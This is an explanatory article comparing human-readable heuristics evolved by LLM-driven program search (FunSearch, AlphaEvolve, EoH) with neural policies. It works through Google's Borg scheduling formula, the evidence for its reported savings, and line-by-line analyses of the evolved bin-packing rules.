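# Running human-readable evolved heuristics in production instead of neural policies

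## Rules, neural policies and evolved code in running systems

Large computer systems make the same small decisions repeatedly. A data center has to pick a machine for each job that arrives. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run, has to decide for each function whether to copy its body into the places that call it. Finding the best answer every time would take too long, so engineers use heuristics, quick rules that give good but not provably best decisions. An evolved heuristic comes from a computer search that generates many candidate programs, scores them and builds on those that do well. The resulting heuristic is ordinary source code. The main alternative is a neural policy, a trained neural network that the system runs for each decision.

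### Decision points and what can fill them

A decision point is the place in a running system where a rule or a neural network picks one of the allowed options. For example, when someone on the seventh floor of an office building calls an elevator, the controller may have four to choose from. If one is out for repair, the controller excludes it and scores the other three. The score could be the negative of the number of floors the elevator has to travel, minus ten if it is heading the wrong way. The controller then sends the elevator with the highest score.

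That calculation is a scoring function, which compiler writers usually call a priority function. The code that ruled out the broken elevator is part of the outer checks, which allow only valid options, whatever their scores. A terrible scoring function can leave someone on the top floor waiting a long time, but it can't send the broken elevator. An engineer can also replace the scoring function without changing the checks.

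Borg, which assigns work to machines in Google's data centers, has the same two parts. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a feasibility check, which finds the machines that meet a task's constraints and have enough room, and then a scoring step, which picks one of them. Google manages these machines in groups, and the median group had about 10,000 machines.

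An engineer can write the scoring formula by hand, like the one for the elevators, then watch how it does and change the ten points to eight or fifteen. *Meta Optimization*, a 2003 paper on compilers by Stephenson, Amarasinghe and colleagues, calls this kind of tuning tedious and describes compiler writers doing it by trial and error.

A neural policy replaces the formula with a network. Every time someone presses a button, the network takes the positions, directions and loads of the elevators as numbers, combines them through layers of learned weights, and outputs a score for each elevator. Engineers can train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network makes choices, usually in a simulator, and training shifts the weights toward choices that earned more reward, such as shorter waits. They can also train it by imitation, recording the choices of an expert (or of a slow program that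 plans well) and adjusting the weights until the network reproduces them.

Once installed, a program found by search looks and runs just like the engineer's rule. But the engineer presumably had a reason for the ten points, and colleagues can ask what it was, whereas an evolved program comes with a score and no author who can explain its choices.

### Online bin packing

Much of the research on evolved heuristics uses online bin packing, a simplified version of the problem of choosing a machine for each job in a data center. Items (the jobs) have different sizes and arrive one at a time. Each must go into one of several equal-sized bins (the machines) before the next arrives, and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. Even when every size is known in advance, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best packing quickly in every large case.

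Three classic rules differ only in how they choose among the bins that have room. First Fit takes the first such bin in the row, Best Fit takes the fullest, and Worst Fit takes the emptiest. All three open a new bin when no existing bin has room.

Suppose each bin holds 10 units and items of sizes 6, 7, 5, 3 and 5 arrive in that order. No two of the first three items fit together, so they go into separate bins A, B and C, leaving 4, 3 and 5 units free. The item of size 3 fits in any of these bins, and the rules differ on where to put it.

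| Rule | Where the 3 goes | Where the last 5 goes | Bins used | Space left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Fit | A | C | 3 | 1 in A, 3 in B |
| Best Fit | B | C | 3 | 4 in A |
| Worst Fit | C | new bin D | 4 | 4 in A, 3 in B, 2 in C, 5 in D |

Worst Fit puts the small item into the only gap that could have held the last item. First Fit and Best Fit both use three bins, but Best Fit leaves its free space in a single bin, so a sixth item of size 4 would still fit. First Fit would have to open a fourth bin for it.

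Best Fit isn't the best rule in general, though, because the best rule depends on what arrives, and that differs between systems. First Fit and Best Fit are proven never to use more than 1.7 times the minimum number of bins, and some sequences of items push both to that limit. Worst Fit can come close to twice the minimum, but it can still be useful on real machines. Verma and colleagues explain that Borg's original scoring method behaved much like Worst Fit. It spread work across all the machines, which left headroom for spikes in load but broke up the free space that large tasks needed. Packing tightly, as Best Fit does, made large tasks easy to place but hurt applications with bursty demand and those whose owners had misjudged how much they would need. Google's engineers settled on a hybrid.

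Each of these rules is also a one-line scoring function. For an item of size *s* and a bin with free space *r*, Best Fit gives the bin a score of *s* − *r*, which is highest where the leftover gap is smallest. Worst Fit gives it *r* − *s*, and First Fit gives it the negative of its position in the row. Endless other formulas are possible, and a person can try only a few of them by hand.

### How the search works

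*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a large language model (LLM), an AI that writes text and code, to try formulas. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates, often by running them in a simulator or on a benchmark. The user can keep most of the starting program fixed as a skeleton and let the LLM change only its scoring function.

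In each round, FunSearch picks two programs from its database, favoring high scorers, and shows them to the language model with the weaker one first. It adds the heading of an empty function below them, and the model writes the body. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of test cases. If the program takes too long, uses too much memory or gives invalid output, the system discards it. Otherwise the program goes into the database with its score, and the model may see it in a later round. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model, typically with about 150 evaluators running on ordinary processors.

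The model can be wrong most of the time without doing much harm, because the evaluator determines which programs are kept. *Mathematical discoveries from program search* treats the model as a source of varied programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. To keep the search from settling early on one mediocre idea, FunSearch splits its programs into separate populations. Every four hours, it replaces the weaker half of these populations, restarting each from the best program in a surviving one. It also favors shorter programs when choosing examples to show the model, which helps keep the results readable.

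For bin packing, the FunSearch runs in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* started from Best Fit, and all of them beat the baseline. Results were less dependable on one hard mathematical problem, where only four of 140 runs found the record solution. FunSearch works best when a fast evaluator exists, the score measures how much better one candidate is than another, and the user can isolate the part to evolve. A decision point with a scoring function and a decent simulator meets all three conditions.

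When the search ends, an engineer copies the winning function into the production system, which then runs without calling the language model. Each decision requires only the arithmetic in the function. AI safety researchers are interested in this arrangement because it uses what a model has learned without running the model. Under microscope AI, a similar proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), people would study a trained network and use the findings to guide their own decisions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the rare mix of skills required keeps most scientists from doing this with networks. An evolved function, however, is already in a language that engineers read.

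AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, judged it on a single score, and needed evaluations that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole code files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Its language models propose changes only to the blocks of code that the user has marked. One evaluation can run for hours on specialized chips and return several scores. The language models are also much stronger, so thousands of samples are enough where FunSearch used millions. An early version of AlphaEvolve found the scoring function that Borg now uses across Google's data centers.

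Letting a system edit hundreds of lines instead of ten makes the result harder to read. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade each candidate for simplicity and add that grade to the scores, but only if users choose this option.

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes a service in which customers provide a starting program and an evaluator, run the evaluator on machines they choose, and deploy the resulting code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has become a core part of Google's infrastructure. For example, AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics that Spanner, a Google database, uses to reorganize stored data, which cut the volume of extra writes to storage by 20%.

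Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve's code search to improve a neural network for electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the network found workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. The network still produces the answers there, rather than an evolved heuristic.

The approach is older than language models. In 2003 Stephenson and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve priority functions, the formulas a compiler uses to rank its options. They started with 400 formulas, one of them the compiler's own and the rest random. Over 50 generations, the computer swapped pieces between the better formulas and occasionally replaced a piece at random. It scored each formula by the speed of the programs that the compiler produced with it, and preferred the shorter of two equally good formulas. The best general-purpose formula for choosing which branches of a program to merge into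 a single block improved performance by an average of 25% on the programs used in the search and 9% on unrelated ones. This gap shows that testing an evolved rule only on the cases used to evolve it can overstate its benefit.

Two arguments from the later debate already appear in that paper. Stephenson and colleagues chose genetic programming partly because they considered its results easier for people to read than neural networks. They also left the surrounding compiler algorithm alone, so that it would keep every optimization legal whatever the formula did. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Meta Optimization*, also lists a second technique, which trained a classifier on labeled examples. Two decades later, language models added a better way to propose changes. Genetic programming needs a person to define the allowed building blocks and mutations for each problem, while a language model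 has learned common patterns from a great deal of human code.

### The case for code over networks

The claim that code makes a better production component than a neural network comes mostly from the people who built these systems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues called decision procedures written in a standard programming language "crucially easier to deploy" than neural networks, which they said typically need specialized hardware and are "notoriously hard" to check against a design specification. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) were milder in the accompanying announcement, *FunSearch*. They granted that neural networks and reinforcement learning had proven effective on problems like bin packing, and said only that they may take significant resources to deploy. In conference slides also titled *FunSearch*, Romera-Paredes (2024) described code as also easier to debug, more understandable,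 more predictable and more scalable.

Novikov and colleagues wrote that Google, which was already using AlphaEvolve's scheduling function, had chosen it over a deep reinforcement learning approach because the code performed better and offered advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment." Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) credited the same four advantages to human-readable code.

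A heuristic can have some of these advantages without the others. If an elevator keeps skipping the seventh floor, an engineer with the formula can put in that morning's numbers and find the ten-point penalty that caused it. With a network, the engineer can replay the same inputs and get the same scores, but no single weight stands for "heading the wrong way." Being able to debug a formula doesn't guarantee that someone can predict what it will do on a morning unlike any so far, even if the formula is short. An engineer may also follow an evolved function line by line and still be unable to say why it packs bins well, though such code might be very easy to deploy.

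The original papers did not measure most of this either. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares FunSearch's bin-packing rules with First Fit and Best Fit, but not with a neural policy. Novikov and colleagues name a neural alternative, but give no figures for how it performed, what it would have cost to run, or how long it would have taken to find its faults.

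## The scheduling function Google runs in its data centers

By May 2024, Google was using a short formula from AlphaEvolve to help Borg decide which machine gets which job. Its inputs are the CPU and memory that the job requests and the CPU and memory that the machine has free. Novikov and colleagues published the code, so anyone can check how it ranks machines. They also published a single figure for how much capacity it saves.

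### How Borg places a job

A job in Borg consists of one or more tasks that run the same program, and the scheduler finds a machine for each task. Verma and colleagues describe a queue that the scheduler scans from highest priority to lowest, taking turns among users so that one large job doesn't block the rest. For each task, the scheduler first rules out the machines that can't run it. A task may need a particular type of processor, for example, or an external network address. The machine also needs enough available resources, and Borg includes those used by lower-priority tasks because it can evict those tasks.

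The scheduler then scores the machines that remain. In 2015, the score favored machines that already had the task's program files, since installing them took about 80% of a typical 25-second startup. It also favored evicting few tasks and spreading tasks across machines that wouldn't all lose power together. Mixing high- and low-priority tasks on one machine raised the score too, because the high-priority tasks could then expand during a spike in load. If the chosen machine lacked room, Borg killed lower-priority tasks there until the new one fit, and put the killed tasks back in the queue.

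Packing machines tightly was only one part of this score, and it's the only part that a formula about CPU and memory can cover. Novikov and colleagues write that Borg picks the machine with the highest score from the evolved function "among other objectives," which they don't list. Borg can therefore still choose a different machine from the one the formula ranks first, perhaps because it already has the program files.

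Google had changed its packing rule before. Its original method was a variant of E-PVM, which combines a machine's resources into a single cost and puts each task where that cost would rise least. This variant behaved much like Worst Fit. Verma and colleagues report that the later hybrid packed Google's workloads about 3–5% more efficiently than Best Fit, but they don't give its formula. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) still describes that hybrid as Borg's current model, although it came out six months after the AlphaEvolve paper.

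### Stranded resources

Google's engineers wanted the hybrid to reduce stranded resources, and the evolved function has the same purpose. Suppose two machines each have 32 CPUs and 128 GB of memory. Four jobs need 2 CPUs and 32 GB each, and four others need 8 CPUs and 8 GB each. If the memory-heavy jobs all go to one machine, they fill its memory and leave 24 CPUs stranded, because no other job can run there without memory. The CPU-heavy jobs then fill the other machine's CPUs and strand 96 GB of its memory.

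If each machine takes two jobs of each kind instead, the total free capacity is still 24 CPUs and 96 GB. But each machine has 12 CPUs and 48 GB free, so either could take a new job that needs 10 CPUs and 40 GB.

In ordinary bin packing, free space never becomes unusable because another resource has run out, so a bin with 3 units free can always take an item of size 3. Novikov and colleagues treat each machine as a bin with two capacities and each job as an item with two sizes, which mathematicians call vector bin packing. This is still a simplification, because Borg also tracks disk space, disk access rates and network ports, which the evolved function ignores. The function therefore can't help when a machine has free CPUs that jobs can't use because its disk is full.

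Borg's users can request any mix of CPU and memory. In 2015, Google didn't make them choose from a few standard sizes, though it published guidelines on which mixes were likely to schedule easily. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers*, drawing on earlier studies, reports that users overestimate their needs in more than 90% of cases and can waste up to 98% of what they request. Better packing doesn't recover that waste, because the evolved function works from the amount a job requests. A job that reserves 32 GB and uses 2 GB counts as a 32 GB job.

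### How the formula ranks machines

Let *x* be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and *y* the share of its free memory. A job that needs 4 CPUs takes *x* = 0.125 of a machine with 32 CPUs free. The function is

score = −(*x* + *y* + *y*/*x* + *x*/*y*)

and the best score is the highest, which means the one closest to zero. Novikov and colleagues call the function remarkably simple, but they don't explain why it works. The analysis below comes from the algebra, not from Google.

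The terms *y*/*x* and *x*/*y* compare the job's memory per CPU with the machine's free memory per free CPU. The ratio *y*/*x* is the first figure divided by the second, so it equals 1 when the two match. The sum of a positive number and its inverse is smallest, at 2, when the number is 1. The two terms add up to 2.5 if the machine has twice or half as much memory per CPU as the job needs, 4.25 if the mismatch is fourfold, and 10.1 if it is tenfold.

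When a job needs CPU and memory in the same ratio as a machine has free, placing it there leaves that ratio unchanged. A machine that receives only such jobs runs out of both at the same time, so neither is stranded.

The sum of the other two terms, *x* + *y*, is close to zero on a machine with plenty of room and reaches 2 when the job fits exactly. If two machines match the job's shape equally well, the function gives the higher score to the one with more free space, as Worst Fit would.

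Here are the scores of five machines for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 8 GB:

| Free on the machine | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | *y*/*x* + *x*/*y* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | −2.25 |
| 32 CPUs, 128 GB | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 2.5 | −2.6875 |
| 8 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| 8 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 |

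The machine with 8 CPUs and 64 GB ranks last, even though the job would fit on it twice. It has 8 GB free per CPU, and the job needs only 2 GB per CPU. Placing the job there would leave 4 CPUs and 56 GB, or 14 GB per CPU, and later jobs would probably use up the CPUs long before the memory.

The low score for the exact fit is harder to explain. Placing the job there would fill the machine completely, and Best Fit would choose it, but the evolved function ranks that machine below one with eight times as much room. Perhaps exact fits are rare in practice, and near fits leave small amounts of capacity that few later jobs can use. Borg's other objectives might also favor tight packing, which would make it unnecessary in the evolved function. On its own, though, the formula spreads work across machines, with the same drawback for large tasks as Borg's original method.

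Extra room can make up for a moderate mismatch in shape. The machine with 32 CPUs and 128 GB has twice as much memory per CPU as the job needs, yet it scores higher than the smaller machine that matches perfectly. Extra room can't make up for a large mismatch, because *x* + *y* is at most 2 on any machine with enough free space for the job, while the ratio terms can grow indefinitely. With a fourfold mismatch, the ratio terms add up to 4.25, so the machine scores below an exact fit no matter how large it is.

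Shape matters even more for small jobs. A job that needs 0.1 CPUs and 0.2 GB uses little of the capacity of either machine with a perfect match and room to spare, and the two machines' scores differ by less than 0.02. A 20% mismatch worsens a machine's score by more than that.

Small requests with unusual ratios of CPU to memory produce much larger differences in score. Verma and colleagues found that 20% of lower-priority tasks asked for less than 0.1 CPUs, because small requests are easy to schedule and the tasks could then run on CPU time that others left unused. Suppose one of them asks for 0.1 CPUs and 4 GB of memory. It scores about −20.1 on the machine with 32 CPUs and 64 GB free, and about −5.3 on the one with 8 CPUs and 64 GB free. The function therefore favors the second machine, where memory might otherwise go to waste, but that machine also has fewer spare CPUs for the task to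 use beyond its request.

Unlike the elevator formula with its ten-point penalty, this one contains no tuned numbers. CPU and memory count equally, so swapping them leaves the score unchanged. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but nothing in the code refers to either. The tailoring must come from the selection, because this formula did better on Google's data than the others AlphaEvolve tried. The formula alone doesn't show which features of the data made it do better, or whether it would also do better in another company's data center.

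### Problems a reader can find in the code

The printed code and the labels on the accompanying plot use the names `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual` for *x* and *y*. These variables hold the share that the job would take, although "residual" normally means what remains. For the job that takes 4 of 32 free CPUs, `cpu_residual` is 0.125, while the share left over is 0.875.

The mistake reverses the meaning of half the formula. The function subtracts both variables from the score, and it favors machines with plenty left over. An engineer who trusted the names would think the variables held the leftover shares, and would expect the function to favor machines with little left over, packing tightly like Best Fit. The engineer could discover the error by putting in one pair of numbers.

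A second problem is division by zero. If a job requests no CPU, *x* is zero and the function can't compute *y*/*x*. If a job requests no memory, the same happens with *x*/*y*. In Python, whose syntax the printed version follows, the function would stop with an error. Google wrote Borg in C++, where dividing a positive decimal number by zero normally gives infinity. Every machine would then score minus infinity, so the scores couldn't be used to rank them.

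It's also unclear what the function counts as free. Borg's filter can let through a machine that has room only if Borg evicts other tasks. If "free" excludes the capacity that evictable tasks are using, a fully booked machine has zero CPUs free, so calculating *x* means dividing by zero. If "free" includes that capacity, the function can't distinguish an empty machine from one where Borg would have to evict several tasks to make room, and some other part of the score has to do so.

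Google's surrounding code may prevent Borg from crashing by setting a minimum request or treating full machines separately, and the production version may differ from the published one. But a reader without access to Google's systems can find these questions in a few minutes and put them to the engineers who run Borg.

### The evidence for the 0.7% saving

AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing rule. Google scored each candidate in a simulator of its data centers, using historical snapshots of the jobs and machines across its fleet. The engineers then tested the winner on more recent workloads and capacity that the search hadn't used. It beat the existing rule, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, with the function continuously recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide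 computing resources that would otherwise be stranded.

In a group of 10,000 machines, 0.7% is the capacity of 70 machines, which Google gets without buying hardware. The formula takes almost no compute to run, since scoring a machine requires four divisions, three additions and one multiplication. The 0.7% is a share of the whole fleet's resources, so it isn't directly comparable to the 3–5% for the earlier hybrid, which measured packing efficiency against Best Fit. It is also a gain over a rule that Google's engineers had already worked on.

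The test on recent workloads guards against overfitting, a common failure. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of systems that use language models to improve computing infrastructure, warns that evolved policies can overfit the evaluator, meaning they score well there but worse elsewhere. New workloads can expose a rule that suits only the old ones. But if Google ran the test in the same simulator, it couldn't have exposed a rule that exploits the simulator's inaccuracies.

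Google has had a detailed simulator since at least 2015. Verma and colleagues describe one called Fauxmaster, which contains a complete copy of the code that runs Borg's central controller and can replay saved states of real machines. Engineers used it to debug failures and to work out how many more jobs of a given type would fit. Novikov and colleagues don't name the simulator that AlphaEvolve used, so it may or may not be derived from Fauxmaster.

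Measurements on the live fleet are the strongest evidence for the function because they don't depend on a simulator correctly modeling how jobs behave. Of the systems in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* that evolve scheduling rules, only some have reported tests on real clusters, and only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment.

But Google has published very little about those measurements. The engineers had to estimate how much capacity the old rule would have stranded with the same jobs. They might have run the two rules on different groups of machines at the same time, or compared the fleet before and after the change, in which case a change in the jobs themselves could have affected the result. Novikov and colleagues don't say which method Google used, how long the measurements lasted, or how the 0.7% combines CPU with memory. They also don't report how much capacity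 the old rule stranded, so we can't tell whether the new one recovered most of the waste or a small part of it.

They also don't report how much the saving varied. An average of 0.7% could mean that almost every group of machines gained a little, or that half of them gained 2% and the other half lost 0.6%. In the second case, Google might do better with different rules for different groups.

### The neural network Google turned down

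Novikov and colleagues claim that the code outperformed deep reinforcement learning, but they give no figures. They also don't report the network's size, its inputs, how long Google trained it, or whether it ever made decisions on real machines. A network limited to the same four numbers would have had little information beyond what the formula uses. One that also received data on which jobs were waiting might have found better placements, but would have been harder to build and run.

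Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that a typical reinforcement learning agent "might get better results" at scheduling jobs in a data center, but nobody would know how to debug it if something broke. He said engineers would rather have code they can interpret. According to Sequoia Capital's written summary of the interview, engineers prefer such code even when it performs slightly worse.

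The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. Kohli was explaining why the team began searching for programs, so he may have been describing an expectation about networks in general, while the paper refers to a particular one. But if the network performed worse, Google gave up nothing by choosing code, and its decision is little evidence of how much it values readability. If a network could have recovered, say, 1% of the fleet instead of 0.7%, Google gave up the capacity of 30 machines in every 10,000 for readability. Without the network's results, outsiders can't tell which is true.

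### Whether Google still uses it

When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, they said that the function had been in production for over a year. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, published in December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria again said that it continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's global computing resources. This is Google's most recent mention of the saving. The article probably repeats the original measurement, since the figure hadn't changed in seven months and the article was introducing a product to customers.

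Google's two main accounts of AlphaEvolve in 2026 don't mention the scheduling function. The review that Novikov and colleagues published in May covers chip design, the Spanner database and better rules for what to keep in fast temporary storage. The July announcement by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius has a similar list. Both concentrate on newer results, so the omission is weak evidence that Google has replaced the function. But Google could easily have replaced it without saying so, since it published nothing about this function until it had been running for a year.

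## What FunSearch's bin-packing rules do, read line by line

Google published the Borg formula but very little about its performance, whereas the code and test results for FunSearch's bin-packing rules are both public. Researchers call the two best rules c12 and c14, after the figures in which they appear. Experts could work out most of c12 by reading it, but they had to run experiments to find out how c14 chooses a bin, even though it is only four lines long.

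### Results on simulated items

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested c12 on four sets of cases from the OR-Library, a public collection of benchmark problems. The bins hold 150 units, and the item sizes are whole numbers spread evenly between 20 and 100. They tested c14 with bins of 100 units and sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which they chose because it resembles many real scheduling problems. About 87% of those items are between 20 and 65 units.

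The table shows the percentage by which each rule's bin count exceeded a lower bound on the number of bins needed when every item's size is known in advance.

| Test set | Items per case | First Fit | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
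| Weibull 5k | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

A thousand items with an average size of 60 need at least 400 bins of 150 units. Best Fit used about 20 more, and c12 about 10 more. In the longest Weibull test, which needs about 40,000 bins, Best Fit used roughly 1,500 extra and c14 about 12, though that test was a single case. The gain is small when there are few items. With 120 items, c12 saved about one bin for every four cases.

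The test cases were new, but their item sizes followed the same distributions as those in the training cases. FunSearch evolved c12 on 20 random cases of 120 items, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues picked the winner using 20 more cases of 250 items. They ran FunSearch ten times on the Weibull sizes, and the resulting rules averaged 0.44% extra bins on the 10,000-item set.

All of these items came from random number generators. There is no public evidence that anyone has put c12 or c14 into production. Fawzi and Romera-Paredes wrote that FunSearch's solutions "could potentially be slotted into a variety of real-world industrial systems," but neither their announcement nor Romera-Paredes's 2024 slides name a system that uses either rule. Borg's function came from a separate search with AlphaEvolve.

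### How c12 avoids useless gaps

c12 scores each bin by the gap that would remain after the item went in:

| Gap left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose bin A has 75 units free, bin B has 90, and an item of size 60 arrives. It would leave a gap of 15 in A or 30 in B. Best Fit puts it in A. c12 scores A at 0.97 and B at 0.99, so it puts the item in B.

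No item is smaller than 20, so the 15 units that Best Fit leaves in A will stay empty. After c12's choice, A has 75 units free and B has 30, and both can take more items. If items of 70 and 25 arrive next, c12 puts the 70 in A and the 25 in B. Best Fit has to put the 70 in B, which leaves 15 units in A and 20 in B, so the 25 needs a new bin.

c12 doesn't win every time. If the next item had been an 85, it would have fitted into the 90 units that Best Fit left free in B, while c12 would have needed a new bin. But c12 creates fewer useless gaps, which saves bins on average. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave this explanation themselves, noting that Best Fit may leave gaps of 18 or 19 that no item can fill. c12 does accept gaps of up to 7, which are just as useless, but each of those wastes less than 5% of a bin.

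c12 also opens new bins when it doesn't have to, which First Fit, Best Fit and Worst Fit never do. If A were the only bin in use, c12 would still not put the 60 there. An empty bin would keep 90 units free and score 0.99, so c12 would open one.

Herrmann and Pallez made the most detailed study of these rules in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025, revised June 2026). They noticed that much of c12 has no effect. The largest item is 100, so an empty bin always has at least 50 units free after taking an item, and it scores 0.99. An empty bin is always available, so a bin scoring between 0.9 and 0.98 is never chosen. A single branch could replace the six that assign those scores. An engineer reading the code could waste time working out why a gap of 9 scores worse than a gap of 12, although the difference never changes a decision.

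Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed unused lines from the code before publishing it, so the program presumably uses these six branches to calculate scores.

Herrmann and Pallez reduced c12 to two steps. If any bin would have 7 units or less left, the simplified rule uses Best Fit among those bins. Otherwise, it uses First Fit among the bins that would have more than 21 left. This rule differs slightly from c12, which treats gaps of 4 and 5 as equally good. But in 1,000 random cases of 500 items, the two performed about the same, and c12 used 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on average.

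### Where c12 does worse than Best Fit

If an item of 75 arrives, then an item of 60, and then nothing else, Best Fit uses one bin and c12 uses two. Keeping bins open for a better match helps only if enough items follow. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 does worse than Best Fit on average when there are fewer than 90 items. This explains why c12's lead was so small in the OR1 tests, which had 120 items, and grew in the longer tests.

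This weakness might still matter in a data center, even though data centers receive far more than 90 jobs. Jobs finish and free their space, while items in these tests stay in their bins forever. On a real machine, a gap of 15 could grow when a neighboring job ends, so c12 might gain less by avoiding it. The published tests don't cover jobs that finish.

The table of scores shows that c12 has a worse problem with identical items. If every item has size 67, two fit in a bin with 16 units to spare, but c12 gives a bin already holding one item a score of 0.98 and an empty bin 0.99. It therefore puts each item in its own bin and uses twice as many bins as Best Fit. The same happens with identical items of any size from 65 to 71. Random sizes between 20 and 100 would almost never produce such a sequence, but a data center easily could, since one Borg job can contain many identical tasks.

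Anyone can work this out with the table and a pencil, without running c12. This is an advantage of having the rule as code.

### c14 and the neighboring bin

c14 is harder to work out. For an item of size *s*, it first gives each bin with free space *r* the value

(*r* − *c*)²/*s* + *r*²/*s*² + *r*²/*s*³

where *c* is the free space in the emptiest bin, normally 100. The value is high for a bin that the item would nearly fill and low for an almost empty one. The next line of code puts a minus sign in front of the value for every bin except those that the item would fill exactly. If the program stopped there, it would choose an exact fit when one existed and otherwise open a new bin nearly every time.

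The last step takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the bin before it in the row. A bin therefore scores well if it has plenty of room, or if the bin before it has little.

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two bins are partly full, with 50 and 70 units free, and the others are empty. Before the subtraction, the bin with 50 free scores −64.1, the one with 70 free scores −25.6, and each empty bin scores −6.4. The final scores depend on the order of the bins:

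| Free space, in row order | Final scores | Where the item goes |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 70, 100, 100 | −6.4, −57.7, 38.5, 19.2, 0 | The bin with 70 free |
| 100, 70, 50, 100, 100 | −6.4, −19.2, −38.5, 57.7, 0 | A new bin |

Swapping the order of two bins makes the rule c14 open a new bin, even though the item and the free space are the same. In a data center, an engineer who sorted the list of machines differently would change where jobs went without editing the rule.

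Because of the subtraction, c14 also never uses the first bin in the row, except for an item of size 100. No bin comes before it, so nothing offsets its negative score, while an empty bin that follows another empty bin scores 0, which is higher. Skipping the first bin doesn't affect the result of a test that counts only the bins in use, but it would leave a real machine idle.

Herrmann and Pallez write that they could not understand the subtraction from the code alone. They thought from the formula that c14 might resemble Worst Fit, so they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with the one Worst Fit would have made. The two rules usually chose the same bin when neither opened a new one. But c14 often opened a new bin when a partly full one had room. The researchers measured the gap that Worst Fit would have left in those cases, and it was usually below about 21.

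They pieced together an approximate description of c14 from this. It takes an exact fit if there is one. Otherwise it uses Worst Fit if the gap left would be more than about 20 units, and opens a new bin if not. This is much the same idea as c12. A smaller gap would probably stay empty for a long time, because only 8.4% of the Weibull items are smaller than 20 (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, slides for a July workshop). c14 also needs many items to work well, and with few it does even worse against Best Fit than c12 does.

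The number 21 does not appear in c14's code. Herrmann and Pallez needed scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments to find it, including failed attempts they left out of the paper. Their description still differs noticeably from what c14 does. They conclude that the work was no different from studying a black box. The same experiments would have worked on a neural policy, since they needed only its decisions.

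### The EoH rule

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduces EoH, a system intended to make the search more explicit. A language model describes each new rule in plain English before writing the code, and EoH evolves the descriptions and the code together. For bin packing, EoH needed about 2,000 requests to the language model, while FunSearch needed around a million.

EoH used the same kind of Weibull item sizes as c14, and the two rules perform similarly. Both used 0.80% extra bins with 5,000 items. c14 used fewer extra bins with 10,000 items (0.33% against 0.61%), and the EoH rule used fewer with 1,000 (2.24% against 3.78%). When Liu and colleagues increased the bin capacity to 500 and packed 1,000 items, c14 used 6.75% extra bins, more than Best Fit's 4.50%, while the EoH rule used 2.13%.

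In its English description, the rule is "a weighted average of the utilization ratio, dynamic adjustment, and an exponentially decaying factor." This lists the parts of the formula, but a reader can't tell from it which bin an item will go into.

The formula itself is more helpful. If *g* is the gap that would remain, the score is

*r*/((e^*g* + 0.7) × e^*g*) + (*s*/*r*) × √*g* + 0.3

with an extra 0.5 if the gap is more than three times the size of the item. The first term is large for an exact fit and almost disappears once the gap reaches 3. The second term is highest when the gap equals the size of the item. It is small for a narrow gap because √*g* is small, and it falls again for a very wide one because *r* is large.

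Unlike c14, the EoH rule ignores neighboring bins, so each bin can be compared directly with an empty one. For an item of size 40 and bins of 100, a partly full bin beats an empty one only if the item would leave a gap of 0, 1 or at least 27. For items of size *s* between 25 and 49, the minimum for the larger gaps is about *s*²/(100 − *s*). Items of 50 or more go into a bin they fill or almost fill, or into a new one. The rule has the same pattern as c12 and c14, but the range of gaps it avoids depends on the item's size.

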